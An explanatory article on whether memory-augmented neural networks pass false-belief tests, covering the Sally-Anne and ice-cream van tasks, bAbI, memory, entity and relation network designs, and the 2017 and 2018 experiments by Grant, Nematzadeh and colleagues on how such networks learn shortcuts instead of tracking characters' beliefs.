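# Can memory-augmented neural networks tell what a character believes from what is true? False-belief tests in story question answering

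## The false-belief test and the memory networks it was applied to

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to reason from them. The usual test for it is the false-belief test, a short story in which one character misses a change and is left with a false belief, followed by a question about what that character will do. Psychologists devised the test for children. From 2017 on, researchers rewrote it as a few plain sentences and gave it to memory-augmented neural networks. These networks have an explicit store of vectors, which they fill from a story and consult to answer a question.

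In the best-known false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box, and then Sally comes back. Versions for machines often replace the marble with milk, the basket with a fridge and the box with a pantry, but keep the plot. A network that has learned to follow objects through a story should have little trouble with "where is the milk?" The researchers wanted to know whether it could also answer "where does Sally think it is?", when no sentence states the answer and the latest sentence about the milk suggests the wrong one.

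### The tests with children

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, predicted that autistic children would be unable to attribute beliefs to others, and compared them with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome. Their puppet play simplified one that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner had published two years earlier. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018), which later applied the test to neural networks, lists the three questions that follow the play. The belief question is where Sally will look for her marble (in the basket), the reality question is where the marble really is (in the box), and the memory question is where it was in the beginning (in the basket). The last two are controls. A child who gets them wrong has lost track of the story, so a right answer to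 the belief question would be weak evidence that the child understands Sally's belief.

The belief has to be false because, if Sally stays and watches the marble being moved, a child can predict where she will look just by reporting where it is. Bloom and German (2000) explain that this doesn't work when the belief is at odds with the world, so a correct prediction has to come from the mental state. The version in which Sally stays is still useful because, in the false-belief story, the basket is the answer to both the belief question and the memory question. A child could therefore pass by naming the marble's first place whenever the question is about Sally. That habit gives the wrong answer when Sally has seen the move, so only the two versions together require an answer that depends on what she saw.

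When asked where Sally will look, children under four tend to name the box, where the marble is. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017) report that, in hundreds of studies, children younger than four fail false-belief tests but pass the matching true-belief ones, and children older than four pass the false-belief tests. Nematzadeh and colleagues put the change a little earlier, at about three. The younger children's results are what one would expect if they answered every question about Sally according to what is true. Psychologists still dispute what exactly the older children have acquired.

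The Sally-Anne question is a first-order question, about where a character will look. A second-order question is about where one character thinks another will look. Perner and Wimmer introduced the standard second-order test in 1985. John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park, and the seller tells them he will stay there. Mary goes home. The seller then changes his mind and tells John that he is moving to the church. On the way, the seller meets Mary and tells her too, but John does not know this. Where does John think Mary will go for ice cream? The right answer is the park, because John falsely believes that Mary still thinks the van is there, when she knows it has moved. The controls are similar to those in the Sally-Anne test. In one later use of the story, described in *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, the experimenters asked the second-order question only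 if the child had passed a memory question and a reality question.

Children pass second-order false-belief tests later, though how much later depends on how the story is told. Perner and Wimmer found success at six and seven, and Grueneisen et al. (2015) summarise later research as showing understanding by around six and not before. Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues (2025), in *Desires and beliefs*, give seven as the age of emergence on Perner and Wimmer's story and five on a simplified one. The simplified version had fewer characters and scenes, gave feedback on the probe questions and added an easier question about ignorance. They also cite success rates of about 65% at seven and 100% at eleven. In their own experiment, 59 children between five and eight heard newly written second-order stories, and every age group scored below chance when the belief was false. The age at which children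 pass can therefore differ by years between two stories with much the same logical structure, which matters when comparing a network's score with a child's age.

In work with five- and six-year-olds that Bianco and colleagues review, 17% of the children answered second-order questions correctly. Most of the errors came from first-order reasoning, in which the child reported what Mary thinks instead of what John thinks she thinks. The original van story cannot distinguish this error from reporting the van's real position, because both give the answer "the church". *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* describes stories with three locations, in which a child who reports reality, a child who reports a first-order belief and a child who reasons to the second order each name a different place. With two locations, any wrong answer has at least two possible causes,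 whether a child or a network gives it.

### bAbI, where every question is about one world

To give such a test to a neural network, researchers needed stories in a form the networks could already handle. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) had provided such stories in bAbI, a collection of 20 kinds of generated stories with questions, each kind meant to test one simple piece of reasoning. A typical story of the second kind reads "John is in the playground. John picked up the football ..." The question is where the football is. No sentence gives its location, so the network has to combine the first two sentences to answer "playground" and ignore the third, which is irrelevant.

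A small simulator, similar to an old text adventure, generates these stories. Its characters go to places, pick up objects, drop them and give them to each other. A grammar with a vocabulary of about 150 words turns each command into a sentence, varying the verbs. The simulator tracks where everything is, so it can also supply the correct answers. It keeps the stories coherent by, for example, preventing characters from taking an object that someone else is holding.

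That record is why bAbI contains no beliefs. Each character in it has a location and may have a mental state, but the mental states are hunger, thirst or tiredness. The twentieth task uses them in questions such as why John went to the kitchen, after a sentence stating that he is hungry. The record doesn't include where a character thinks an object is, so the simulator could not produce an answer to "where does Sally think the milk is?" No answer depends on who was in the room when something happened. The tenth task comes closest to involving belief, since its answer can be "maybe", but the uncertainty is the reader's. The text places John in one of two locations, and nobody in the story is mistaken.

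bAbI does ask about the past. The third task has questions such as where the apple was before the kitchen, and its stories are long. *What's my model inside of?* (2024) gives them an average of about 52 sentences, of which three matter to the answer. A network that passes this task can recover an earlier location of an object as well as its current one. Weston and colleagues set the pass mark at 95% correct, a figure they call arbitrary, and they were careful about what a pass would mean: a system that fails one of the tasks will probably fail real tasks of the same kind, while a system that solves them all may still be far from full reasoning.

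### The memory network: finding sentences by similarity

The first belief experiments used the end-to-end memory network ("memory network" for short), which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues introduced in *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015). It learns from stories, questions and answers alone, whereas an earlier design by Weston and others also needed training labels marking the sentences that supported each answer.

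It starts by turning each sentence into a vector. Every word has a learned vector, and in the simplest version the network adds up the vectors of the words in sentence $i$:

$$m_i = \sum_j A x_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the $j$th word of the sentence and $A$ is a learned matrix that holds the word vectors. A second learned matrix, $C$, gives another vector $c_i$ for the same sentence. The network uses $m_i$ to find the sentence and retrieves $c_i$ as its content. A third matrix, $B$, turns the words of the question into a vector $u$.

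Next comes the step known as attention. The network takes the inner product of $u$ with each $m_i$, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and converts these scores into weights that are positive and add up to one:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(u \cdot m_i) = \frac{e^{u \cdot m_i}}{\sum_j e^{u \cdot m_j}}$$

The retrieved content is the weighted sum $o = \sum_i p_i c_i$. To answer, the network adds $o$ to $u$, multiplies the result by a final learned matrix $W$, and applies another softmax, this time over the vocabulary, to get $\hat{a} = \mathrm{softmax}(W(o+u))$. Because every step is differentiable, training can use the error in the answer to compute a gradient for every matrix and adjust them all together.

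One such read is rarely enough. In the football story, the question shares a word with the sentence about picking up the football, but not with the sentence that places John in the playground. So the network reads again with a new query, $u^{k+1} = u^k + o^k$, which includes information from the previous read. Sukhbaatar and colleagues call each read a hop and normally used three. In one of their examples, John takes the milk and then moves to the hallway. When the question is where the milk is, the first read puts 0.88 of its weight on the sentence about taking the milk, and the third puts all of it on the sentence about the hallway. For a single network trained on all the tasks, with 10,000 examples per task, the error on questions that require two facts, like this one, was 62% with one read and 1.3% with two.

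Adding up word vectors loses the order of the words, so that "what is north of the bedroom?" and "what is the bedroom north of?" become the same vector. The remedy is to multiply each word vector, component by component, by weights that depend on the word's place. For component $k$ of $d$, and word $j$ of $J$, the weight is

$$l_{kj} = \left(1 - \frac{j}{J}\right) - \frac{k}{d}\left(1 - \frac{2j}{J}\right)$$

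so that the low components favour words near the start and the high components favour words near the end. On the bAbI task that depends on exactly this distinction, the change brought the error down from 32% to 3.8%.

The order of the sentences matters more for belief. The network doesn't otherwise track this order, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues add a learned vector to each memory for the sentence's position, counted back from the question: $m_i = \sum_j A x_{ij} + T_A(i)$. The content vectors $c_i$ get their own position vectors from a matrix $T_C$. In another of their examples, John goes to the bedroom and later to the bathroom, and the question is where he is. The first read puts a weight of 0.37 on the bedroom sentence and 0.60 on the bathroom sentence, and the second puts 0.98 on the bathroom sentence. The two sentences have nearly the same form, so the preference for the later one must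 come mainly from the position vectors.

#### A worked example with Sally

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a sentence gets 1 point for sharing the word "milk" with the question, 1 for sharing "Sally", and 1 from its position vector if it is the latest of the story's three sentences.

| Sentence | Score for "where is the milk?" | Weight | Score for "where does Sally think the milk is?" | Weight |
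|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally put the milk in the fridge. | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Sally left the kitchen. | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Anne moved the milk to the pantry. | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.42 |

For the first question, the pantry sentence gets two thirds of the weight, and the answer is right. For the second, the fridge and the pantry tie, because the word "Sally" shifts weight towards sentences that mention her, regardless of what she saw.

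Now replace the middle sentence with "Sally opened the window". Sally is in the room when Anne moves the milk, so the right answer changes from the fridge to the pantry. Every number in the table stays the same. This would be so with other numbers too. Dividing one softmax weight by another gives

$$\frac{p_1}{p_3} = e^{\,u \cdot (m_1 - m_3)}$$

and the middle sentence does not appear in it. In a single read, whatever that sentence reports, it cannot change how the first and the third compare. Its content does enter the sum $o$, but only as an added term. An added term can favour a particular word, such as "fridge", and cannot favour whichever container came first, so it is no general help when the containers vary from story to story.

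A second read could solve the problem. If training had led the first read to focus on Sally's departure, the new query would contain that sentence's position vector, and the network could learn position vectors whose inner products are high for sentences before the departure and low for those after it. If the second read's scores were 3, 0 and 1, the fridge sentence would get a weight of about 0.84 and the pantry sentence about 0.11. But the memory holds only sentences and their positions, with no record of who was present, so the network has to work out presence during its reads by matching vectors.

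### The entity network: overwriting as it goes

*Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016) introduced the entity network, which has a fixed set of memory cells, 20 in the bAbI experiments, instead of storing the sentences themselves. The network updates these cells sentence by sentence, before it receives any question. Each cell $j$ has a key $w_j$, which is learned in training and then stays fixed, and a content $h_j$, which changes with the story. For example, a cell might come to represent Mary, with her current location as its content.

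When a sentence arrives as a vector $s_t$, each cell computes a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far the cell will change:

$$g_j = \sigma(s_t \cdot h_j + s_t \cdot w_j)$$

The first term opens the gate when the sentence matches the cell's content, and the second opens it when the sentence matches the cell's key. Henaff and colleagues illustrate the first term with a story in which Mary picks up a ball and then goes to the garden. The second sentence does not mention the ball, but if the ball's cell already contains "Mary", the first term can open its gate, and the cell can update the ball's location along with hers. The cell then computes a candidate $\tilde{h}_j = \phi(U h_j + V w_j + W s_t)$, using matrices that all cells share. It adds $g_j \tilde{h}_j$ to its content and rescales the result to length one.

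Rescaling makes the network forget. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three perpendicular directions represent the fridge, pantry and table, and that the milk's cell starts at $(1, 0, 0)$, pointing towards the fridge. When the milk moves to the pantry, the gate opens fully and the candidate is $(0, 2, 0)$. The sum, $(1, 2, 0)$, rescales to about $(0.45, 0.89, 0)$. After the same kind of update for a move to the table, the cell is about $(0.20, 0.40, 0.89)$. The fridge component has fallen to a fifth of its original value, although nothing in the story contradicts the milk having been there.

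The entity network tracks the present very well. Henaff and colleagues tested it on a task in which two agents move about a ten-by-ten grid and the goal is to give each agent's final location. After 40 steps, the memory network was wrong about 90% of the time and the entity network was never wrong. They also examined a variant with one cell for each character, object and place. After a bAbI story, the cell of every character and object held the correct final location. The entity network was the first to pass all 20 bAbI tasks when trained on each separately. The word "overwriting" can mislead, though, because the network passed even the third task, which asks for a past location, with an error of 4.1%. When training requires it, the network can preserve some information about the past despite the rescaling.

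Henaff and colleagues write that such a network may learn basic constraints on the world, for instance that an object cannot be in two places at once. This is useful for bAbI, but a false-belief story requires the network to track both where the milk is and where Sally believes it is.

Another difficulty is that the cells have no direct connection to one another. Each cell's update depends on the sentence and on the cell's own key and content. Suppose one cell holds Sally's belief about the milk. If Anne moves the milk while Sally is out of the room, that cell's gate should stay shut, but the cell has no access to another cell that records where Sally is. The cell would have to store Sally's location itself, along with the place where she last saw the milk.

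### The relation network: adding up pairs

Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, dispensed with both kinds of store. Their relation network takes every pair of sentences together with the question, passes each pair through the same small network $g$, adds up the results and passes the total through a second network $f$:

$$a = f\Big(\sum_{i,j} g(o_i, o_j, q)\Big)$$

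Each $o_i$ is a vector for one sentence, tagged with the sentence's position because the sum would otherwise be the same whatever order the sentences came in. The experiments used at most the 20 sentences immediately before the question, which makes up to 400 pairs, and left out anything earlier.

Pairs work fairly well for the simplest false-belief story. Suppose $g$ scores each place where Sally might think the milk is (the numbers are again invented). The pair in which Sally puts the milk in the fridge and Anne later moves it to the pantry adds one to the pantry's score, because the pantry is the later place. The pair in which Sally leaves and Anne then moves the milk subtracts two from the pantry's score, because Sally missed the move. The pantry ends at minus one and the fridge at zero, so $f$ picks the fridge. If Sally opens a window instead of leaving, the second pair doesn't change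 the scores, and $f$ picks the pantry. With more departures and returns, the number of pairs grows, but $f$ still receives only their total. The bAbI results hint at the same limit. Under joint training, the relation network passed 18 of the 20 tasks. It failed the two that require chaining two facts and three facts, with about 92% and 83.5% correct. By Santoro and colleagues' count, the memory network passed 14 tasks under joint training and the entity network 16.

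### Three places for one object

By 2018, bAbI was nearly solved, and Nematzadeh and colleagues could ask whether the same networks would handle beliefs. They attributed the difficulty to inconsistent states, which are descriptions of the same object that cannot all be true at once, such as its past location, its present location and where a character believes it is. In the Sally story, these are the fridge, the pantry and the fridge, respectively.

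Descriptions that put the milk in two different places are inconsistent only when they leave out the time or the person who holds the belief. "The milk was in the fridge at the start" and "the milk is in the pantry now" are both true, and so are "the milk is in the pantry" and "Sally thinks the milk is in the fridge". A network therefore has to store or recover that extra information along with the location, and the three designs lack different parts of it.

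The memory network stores all the sentences, up to 50 in the original experiments, each with its position vector, so both the past and the present are available to retrieve. To answer a question about belief, it would need either a reliable way to find the relevant departure in one read and the last sentence before it in the next, or a store that already marks which character witnessed which sentence. A second-order question adds at least one more event to find, such as Sally's return after Anne has gone.

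The entity network has to store every location it might be asked about before it receives the question. With two characters and one object, there are six: the object's first location, its present one, each character's belief, and each character's belief about the other's. A typical bAbI world has four characters and three objects, which makes 18 locations per object and 54 in all, and the network has only 20 cells. Each cell is a vector of 100 numbers and can hold more than one location, so these counts don't prove the task impossible. But each location would need protection from the rescaling and a gate that opens only for events the right character saw.

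The relation network gets the order of events from its tags. Its function $g$ would need to detect, for any pair, whether a character's absence covers a move, and $f$ would need to recover from the sum of $g$'s outputs which absence went with which move. This is feasible for one departure and one move, but harder when a story contains several episodes with the same people and containers. Nematzadeh and colleagues later reported that all three designs failed on such stories.

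In a first-order false belief of this sort, Sally believes the milk is still where it was when she left the room. A network that can already retrieve past locations, as the memory and entity networks did on bAbI's third task, only needs to identify that moment, which requires keeping track of who was in the room.

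## Training experiments: does a memory network learn how actions cause beliefs?

A memory network could in principle use its reads and position vectors to work out who was in the room. Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017), in *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?*, tested whether it would learn to do so through training. They reasoned that a network that had learned how actions cause beliefs, and how beliefs cause actions, should handle a kind of story left out of its training. The network failed on those stories, and they concluded that it was memorising. The failure is clear, but several of their results better fit the explanation that the network learned simple rules that happened to work on its training stories.

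### Stories with and without a stated belief

Grant and colleagues generated their stories in much the same way as bAbI's. A template fixes the order of events, and a program fills in the people, objects and containers. In a template's name, A stands for an action, B stands for a belief, and brackets mean that the story doesn't state the belief.

| Template | Story | Question |
|---|---|---|
| BA | States what Sally believes | Where did Sally search for the milk? |
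| AB | Actions only | Where does Sally believe the milk is? |
| A(B)A | Actions only | Where did Sally search for the milk? |

In the true-belief example of A(B)A, Sally put the milk in the pantry and Anne moved it to the fridge. Sally was there throughout, so she searched in the fridge. In the false-belief example, which is the Sally-Anne test, Sally left the kitchen before Anne moved the milk and came back afterwards, so she searched in the pantry.

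The BA stories are easier because the sentence about Sally's belief contains the answer, so the network doesn't have to infer anything. In the true-belief version, Anne moves the milk to the fridge, and the next sentence states that Sally believes it is there. The false-belief version opens with Sally's belief that the milk is in the pantry. She then leaves, Anne moves the milk to the fridge, and Sally returns.

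The AB examples consist of exactly the same sentences as the A(B)A ones. Only the question differs.

### Fifteen training conditions and one test

Grant and colleagues used five groups of training stories: BA alone, AB alone, A(B)A alone, AB and BA together, and all three together. They combined each group with three proportions of false-belief stories (none, half or all), which made 15 training conditions.

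The mixture of AB and BA is the most interesting because it covers both the link from action to belief and the link from belief to action, but no story in it requires both. A network that learned the two links could chain them to answer an A(B)A question. The mixture also contains all the words in the test. In the printed examples, BA stories never use "placed" and AB questions never use "search", so a network trained on only one of these templates might fail only because it had never seen a word.

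The test was always A(B)A, with separate scores for true-belief and false-belief stories. A network had to reach an accuracy of 1.0 on both to succeed, so it could not succeed by always naming the milk's first container or always naming its last.

Grant and colleagues ran each training condition ten times for every setting of the network. They varied the number of reads, the size of the vectors, the number of examples (1,000 or 10,000) and the size of the generated world (5, 10 or 30 entities of each type). Grant (2022) reprints the study in the dissertation *Cognitive analyses of machine learning systems* and adds that the number of examples and the size of the world made no difference. More reads and larger vectors raised accuracy in every condition, and a larger memory lowered it, but the overall pattern stayed the same, so the published plots pool all the settings. If the researchers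 crossed the settings fully, the two example counts, three world sizes and ten repeats alone give 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 runs per training condition.

| Training stories | False-belief test | True-belief test |
|---|---|---|
| BA | Passes | Fails |
| AB | Does better after training on false beliefs only | Does better after training on true beliefs only |
| AB and BA | Fails | Fails |
| A(B)A, half with false beliefs | Median about 55% | Median about 55% |

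Grant and colleagues count the mixture of all three templates among the failures too.

### How BA training passes one test and fails the other

After BA training, the network passed the false-belief test and failed the true-belief test, whatever the proportion of false beliefs in training. Grant and colleagues suggest that it had learned to find the sentence containing Sally and a container. This rule answers every BA training question correctly, because that sentence is always the one stating her belief. Here is the same rule on the two test stories:

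| Test story | Sentence | Sally? | Container? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Sally placed the milk in the pantry. | Yes | Pantry |
| | Anne moved the milk to the fridge. | No | Fridge |
| False belief | Sally placed the milk in the pantry. | Yes | Pantry |
| | Sally exited the kitchen. | Yes | None |
| | Anne moved the milk to the fridge. | No | Fridge |
| | Sally entered the kitchen. | Yes | None |

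The kitchen is a room, so it doesn't count as a container. In both stories, only the sentence about Sally placing the milk meets the rule, and the answer is "pantry". That is right when she missed the move and wrong when she saw it. (The paper's prose has Sally no longer believing that the milk is in the fridge at this point, where its own example requires the pantry.)

A network could also answer every BA training question correctly by naming the first container in the story. This rule gives "pantry" for both tests too, so we can't tell from the scores which of the two rules the network used.

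There is a reason to favour the rule about Sally, though. When BA training included only true beliefs, both sentences of every training story named the right container, so training gave the network no reason to prefer the one about Sally. Yet it still passed the false-belief test. The preference may have been there from the start. According to Grant, the experiments used a scheme from Sukhbaatar and colleagues in which the question and the first read share one set of word vectors. If $v_w$ is the vector for word $w$, the score of sentence $i$ for question $q$ is then

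$$u \cdot m_i = \sum_{w \in q}\ \sum_{w' \in i} v_w \cdot v_{w'}$$

leaving out the position terms. The vectors start as random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The product of two different words' vectors therefore averages zero, while a word's product with itself averages $0.01d$ for vectors of $d$ components. With $d = 20$, each shared word adds about 0.2 to the score, which multiplies the sentence's weight by $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$. Both sentences of the BA story share "milk" with the question, but only one shares "Sally". That sentence starts with a small advantage, and training on true beliefs alone does nothing to remove it.

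If Grant and colleagues had used only the false-belief test, BA training would have looked like a success. Some children show the same pattern. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) reports that many children start to fail the true-belief version at about four, when they begin to pass false-belief tests. They predict that a character who saw the object moved will look for it in its original place, and they stop making this mistake only at around eight to ten. William Fabricius, a developmental psychologist, takes this as evidence that they use a simple rule: a character who has not had an uninterrupted view will make a mistake. In *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026) reply that the children do understand beliefs but find the true-belief question confusingly trivial. In their most informative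 condition, one character has a true belief and another a false one, so asking about the true belief makes more sense. Children who had passed a false-belief screening test got at least 75% correct in this condition at every age, whereas Fabricius's rule would give the right answer only to the false-belief question. A memory network has no expectations about which questions are worth asking, so Rakoczy and Schidelko's explanation can't account for its failure.

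### Training on the test's own template

The A(B)A condition should have been the easy one, because the network trained on stories just like those in the test. When trained only on false-belief stories, it did well only on the false-belief test, as it would by always naming the first container. When trained only on true-belief stories, it did well only on the true-belief test, as it would by always naming the last container. Neither rule works for an even mixture of stories, and training on one lowered the median accuracy to about 55% on both tests, compared with 50% for guessing between the two containers.

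A median of 55% on each test could mean that most runs were guessing story by story, or that some runs settled on the first container and others on the last, so that each did well on one test and badly on the other. The published summary doesn't show which happened.

The result is odd because the network could have passed without representing Sally's belief. In the printed examples, true-belief stories have two sentences and false-belief stories have four. The position vectors count back from the question, so the network can use them to distinguish the two kinds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single read gives a sentence 3 points for containing "milk", and 3 more if it is the last sentence or the fourth from the end. In the true-belief story, the sentence about Sally placing the milk scores 3 and the one about Anne moving it scores 6, so the fridge gets 95% of the weight. In the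 false-belief story, the four sentences score 6, 0, 3 and 3, so the first, about the pantry, gets 91%. If the memory holds only one story at a time, the network can pass both tests this way by counting sentences.

So a perfect score here would have been weak evidence of reasoning about beliefs. The low score is also hard to interpret, because the network usually failed to learn even this solution. That suggests it has trouble learning any rule whose answer depends on a second feature of the story, whether or not that feature involves belief. Grant and colleagues similarly call the task one of conditional reasoning and doubt that the network can solve it reliably. Accuracy did rise in every training condition when they gave each character a separate memory and labelled which sentences that character had witnessed.

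### Chaining the two links

AB training produced much the same results as A(B)A training. The network did better on the false-belief test after training on false beliefs alone, and on the true-belief test after training on true beliefs alone, but it never did well on both. It probably failed to infer the belief from the actions. Since the stories are identical, a failure to connect believing with searching could also explain the AB results, but it wouldn't explain why direct training on questions about searching didn't work either.

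The same problem affects the AB and BA mixture, where the network failed both tests. Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that the network cannot chain the two causal links. That inference requires the network to have learned each link, but they tested it only on A(B)A stories. The A(B)A results cast doubt on whether the network had learned the link from action to belief.

More recent experiments tested whether language models could do each step separately before testing whether they could combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), four language models learned invented facts and recalled each one perfectly. They could combine two of these facts when they wrote out the intermediate step, but scored at chance when they didn't. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models answered a one-step question about a birth year with 99.1% to 100% accuracy. When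 the question needed one more unwritten step, only the largest model, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion words or word pieces of training text, got about half right. These models were chaining facts rather than causal rules, so the comparison is loose. Still, given how hard they found chaining, it would be surprising if a small memory network had learned to do it from 10,000 short stories.

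The model trained on the mixture failed the false-belief test, although the model trained only on BA stories had passed it. The rule about Sally and a container still correctly answers every training question about searching. But the mixture also includes AB stories, in which the container where Sally placed the milk is often the wrong answer. Those stories may have weakened the model's tendency to rely on the sentence about Sally. If so, the more varied training removed a shortcut without teaching the model a better rule.

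### Does the network memorise?

The BA results don't fit a literal reading of Grant and colleagues' claim that the network "is simply memorizing its input". BA training included no A(B)A stories, yet the network answered the false-belief ones correctly. What it learned carried over to some new stories, but not all.

Grant found that the size of the generated worlds had no effect, so the network was probably not storing whole stories with their answers. A two-sentence A(B)A story needs two people, an object and two containers. With five of each type, there are 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 2,000 possible stories. If half of 10,000 training examples are true-belief stories, each possible story has about a 92% chance of appearing at least once. Unless the researchers removed repeats, a network that stored whole stories could have looked up most of the true-belief test answers. With 30 of each type, there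 are almost 23 million possible stories, and lookup would be useless.

Grant's dissertation gives a better description of the problem, which it calls underdetermination. Many different rules can agree on all the training data and disagree on new cases. In BA training, for example, a model can get the same answers by reading off a stated belief, finding where Sally is mentioned with a container, or naming the first container. Only a story with a different structure can distinguish causal understanding from these rules, so holding out a whole template reveals more than holding out individual stories.

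The variation between runs makes it harder to say what the network can do. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had found that the memory network failed badly on a task from some random starting values but not from others. They trained it ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error, whereas Grant and colleagues plotted every run. Both choices are reasonable, but they measure different things. In the later experiments of Nematzadeh and colleagues on single-episode stories, the median accuracy on first-order false-belief questions was about 50%, while the best memory network got everything right. A low median therefore shows that training rarely finds a solution, but not whether the network could represent one.

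Scores on held-out structures can vary between runs even when training succeeds. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reviews experiments in which copies of a network all scored above 99% on the kinds of example they were trained on. On kinds left out of training, the most variable results ranged from close to 0% to over 90%. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) links such differences to a bias toward simple rules and to the mix of examples in the training data. Claims about what a network learns from a set of stories therefore need evidence from many runs, and Grant and colleagues were right to show all of theirs.

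Later studies support their argument from held-out structure. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on three sets of belief stories and conversations, rewarding it for correct answers. Its accuracy rose sharply on the kinds of question it had practised. On a fourth set, kept out of training, it scored between 57% and 62%, compared with 59% for the untrained model when it reasoned in writing. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found that the result can depend on the training data. Training a smaller model on stories that simple rules could solve raised its accuracy from 49.5% to over 93% on the same kind of story, but lowered it from 38.5% to below 33% on another kind. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on stories chosen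 to exclude such shortcuts, rewarding it for reasoning its way to the right answer. Its accuracy on two other datasets rose from 67.5% to 70.4% and from 62% to 71%.

Testing on a held-out structure does not rule out shortcuts, however, because a shortcut can work on the new structure too. Sarangi and Salam's model was trained on first- to third-order questions from one dataset, then scored 94.2% on fourth-order questions but only 73.3% on first-order ones. Zhong and colleagues found that a single rule, based on where the object was when one particular character left, answers 99% of that dataset's third- and fourth-order questions.

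With three templates, it is also hard to tell whether a network failed because of its design or because it saw too few kinds of story. In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on Sally-Anne stories. Each experiment used 112 patterns of people leaving the room and at least a million examples, and kept eight other patterns for testing. Accuracy on first-order questions came close to 100%. Training on stories alone can therefore teach a network to answer such questions, given a different design and far more data.

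Wang and Wang also report that their networks did much better than chance on second-order questions, without having trained on any. Chance is too low a bar here. By their scoring, the answer to "where does A think B thinks the milk is?" is B's own belief if A was still there when B left, and otherwise A's own belief. In their smallest setting, with four characters and three containers, A was still there for 4 of the 12 possible pairs. A network that ignored B and always gave A's belief would be right for the other 8 pairs, and by luck for a third of the 4:

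$$\frac{8}{12} + \frac{4}{12} \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 78\%$$

The network scored 78.7%. With six characters, the same habit would score about 84%, and the network scored 65.9%. A network could get these results without any second-order reasoning.

Nematzadeh and colleagues pointed out a year later that Grant and colleagues' test includes only one question per story, without the control questions that children get. A network that answers "pantry" may simply have failed to track Anne's move.

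## A benchmark that asks about belief, reality and the past

Nematzadeh, Grant, Griffiths and colleagues restored the reality and memory questions in their 2018 benchmark to identify networks that had missed Anne's move. They also added second-order questions and tested the entity network and the relation network alongside the memory network.

### Three kinds of story and four questions

The 2018 benchmark builds three kinds of story from the same few events:

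| Event | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne and Sally enter the kitchen, where the milk is in the fridge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sally leaves | | Yes | Yes |
| Anne moves the milk to the pantry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anne leaves, and then Sally comes back | | | Yes |

The longest story has the same structure as the ice-cream van test. Sally finds out about the new place, as Mary did, and Anne, like John, doesn't know that Sally knows.

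A story can come with any of four questions: memory, reality, first-order (where Sally will look for the milk) or second-order (where Anne thinks Sally will look). Three kinds of story and four questions make 12 combinations, or cells:

| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
| Reality | Pantry | Pantry | Pantry |
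| First-order | Pantry | Fridge | Pantry |
| Second-order | Pantry | Fridge | Fridge |

The memory and reality answers are the same in every story, because the milk always starts in the fridge and ends in the pantry. In the true-belief story, Sally watches the move, so she will look in the pantry. Anne sees her watching and expects her to look there. In the false-belief story, Sally is away during the move, so she will look in the fridge. Anne saw her leave and expects her to look there. In the second-order false-belief story, Sally comes back and sees the milk in the pantry, so she will look there. Anne left before Sally came back, so she still expects Sally to look in the fridge.

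The second-order false-belief story is the only one in which Anne is wrong about what Sally believes. In the other two, a network could answer the second-order question correctly by giving Sally's belief and ignoring Anne. The true-belief story is also needed, because without it "fridge" would be the right answer to every second-order question.

### A returning character sees through the containers

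The derivation for the second-order false-belief story assumes that Sally sees the milk when she walks in. Nematzadeh and colleagues used the rule that all containers are transparent, so a character who enters a room immediately knows where its objects are. An added sentence in which Sally looks inside the pantry would have appeared in only one kind of story, and a network could have learned to give a fixed answer whenever it occurred.

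No sentence in the stories states this rule, and the 2017 stories follow the opposite one. In Grant and colleagues' false-belief story, Sally comes back after the move, and the correct answer is the old container. Under the 2018 rule, the correct answer for the same events would be the new container. Anne leaves in the 2018 version, but this doesn't affect what Sally can see. The 2017 answer matches the original puppet play, in which the basket and the box hide the marble. Most people would probably give the same answer, since they usually can't see inside a closed fridge or pantry.

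The rule also makes the false-belief story slightly odd. Sally is still out of the kitchen when the story ends, and if she went back in to look for the milk, she would see it in the pantry. "Fridge" is therefore correct only if the question is about where she expects to find the milk before she returns.

This matters little for a network trained on the benchmark, which learns the convention from the training answers, but it matters more for a language model that gets the story without training examples. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, by Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), introduced a successor dataset, ToMi, with similar stories. *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* (2024) quotes one in which Benjamin leaves a workshop, Isabella moves some pajamas from a bottle to a drawer, and Benjamin comes back after she has gone.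 GPT-4, asked to reason step by step, answered that Benjamin would still think the pajamas were in the bottle, because he had missed the move. This counted as an error because the benchmark's answer is the drawer, but it would have been correct under the 2017 convention.

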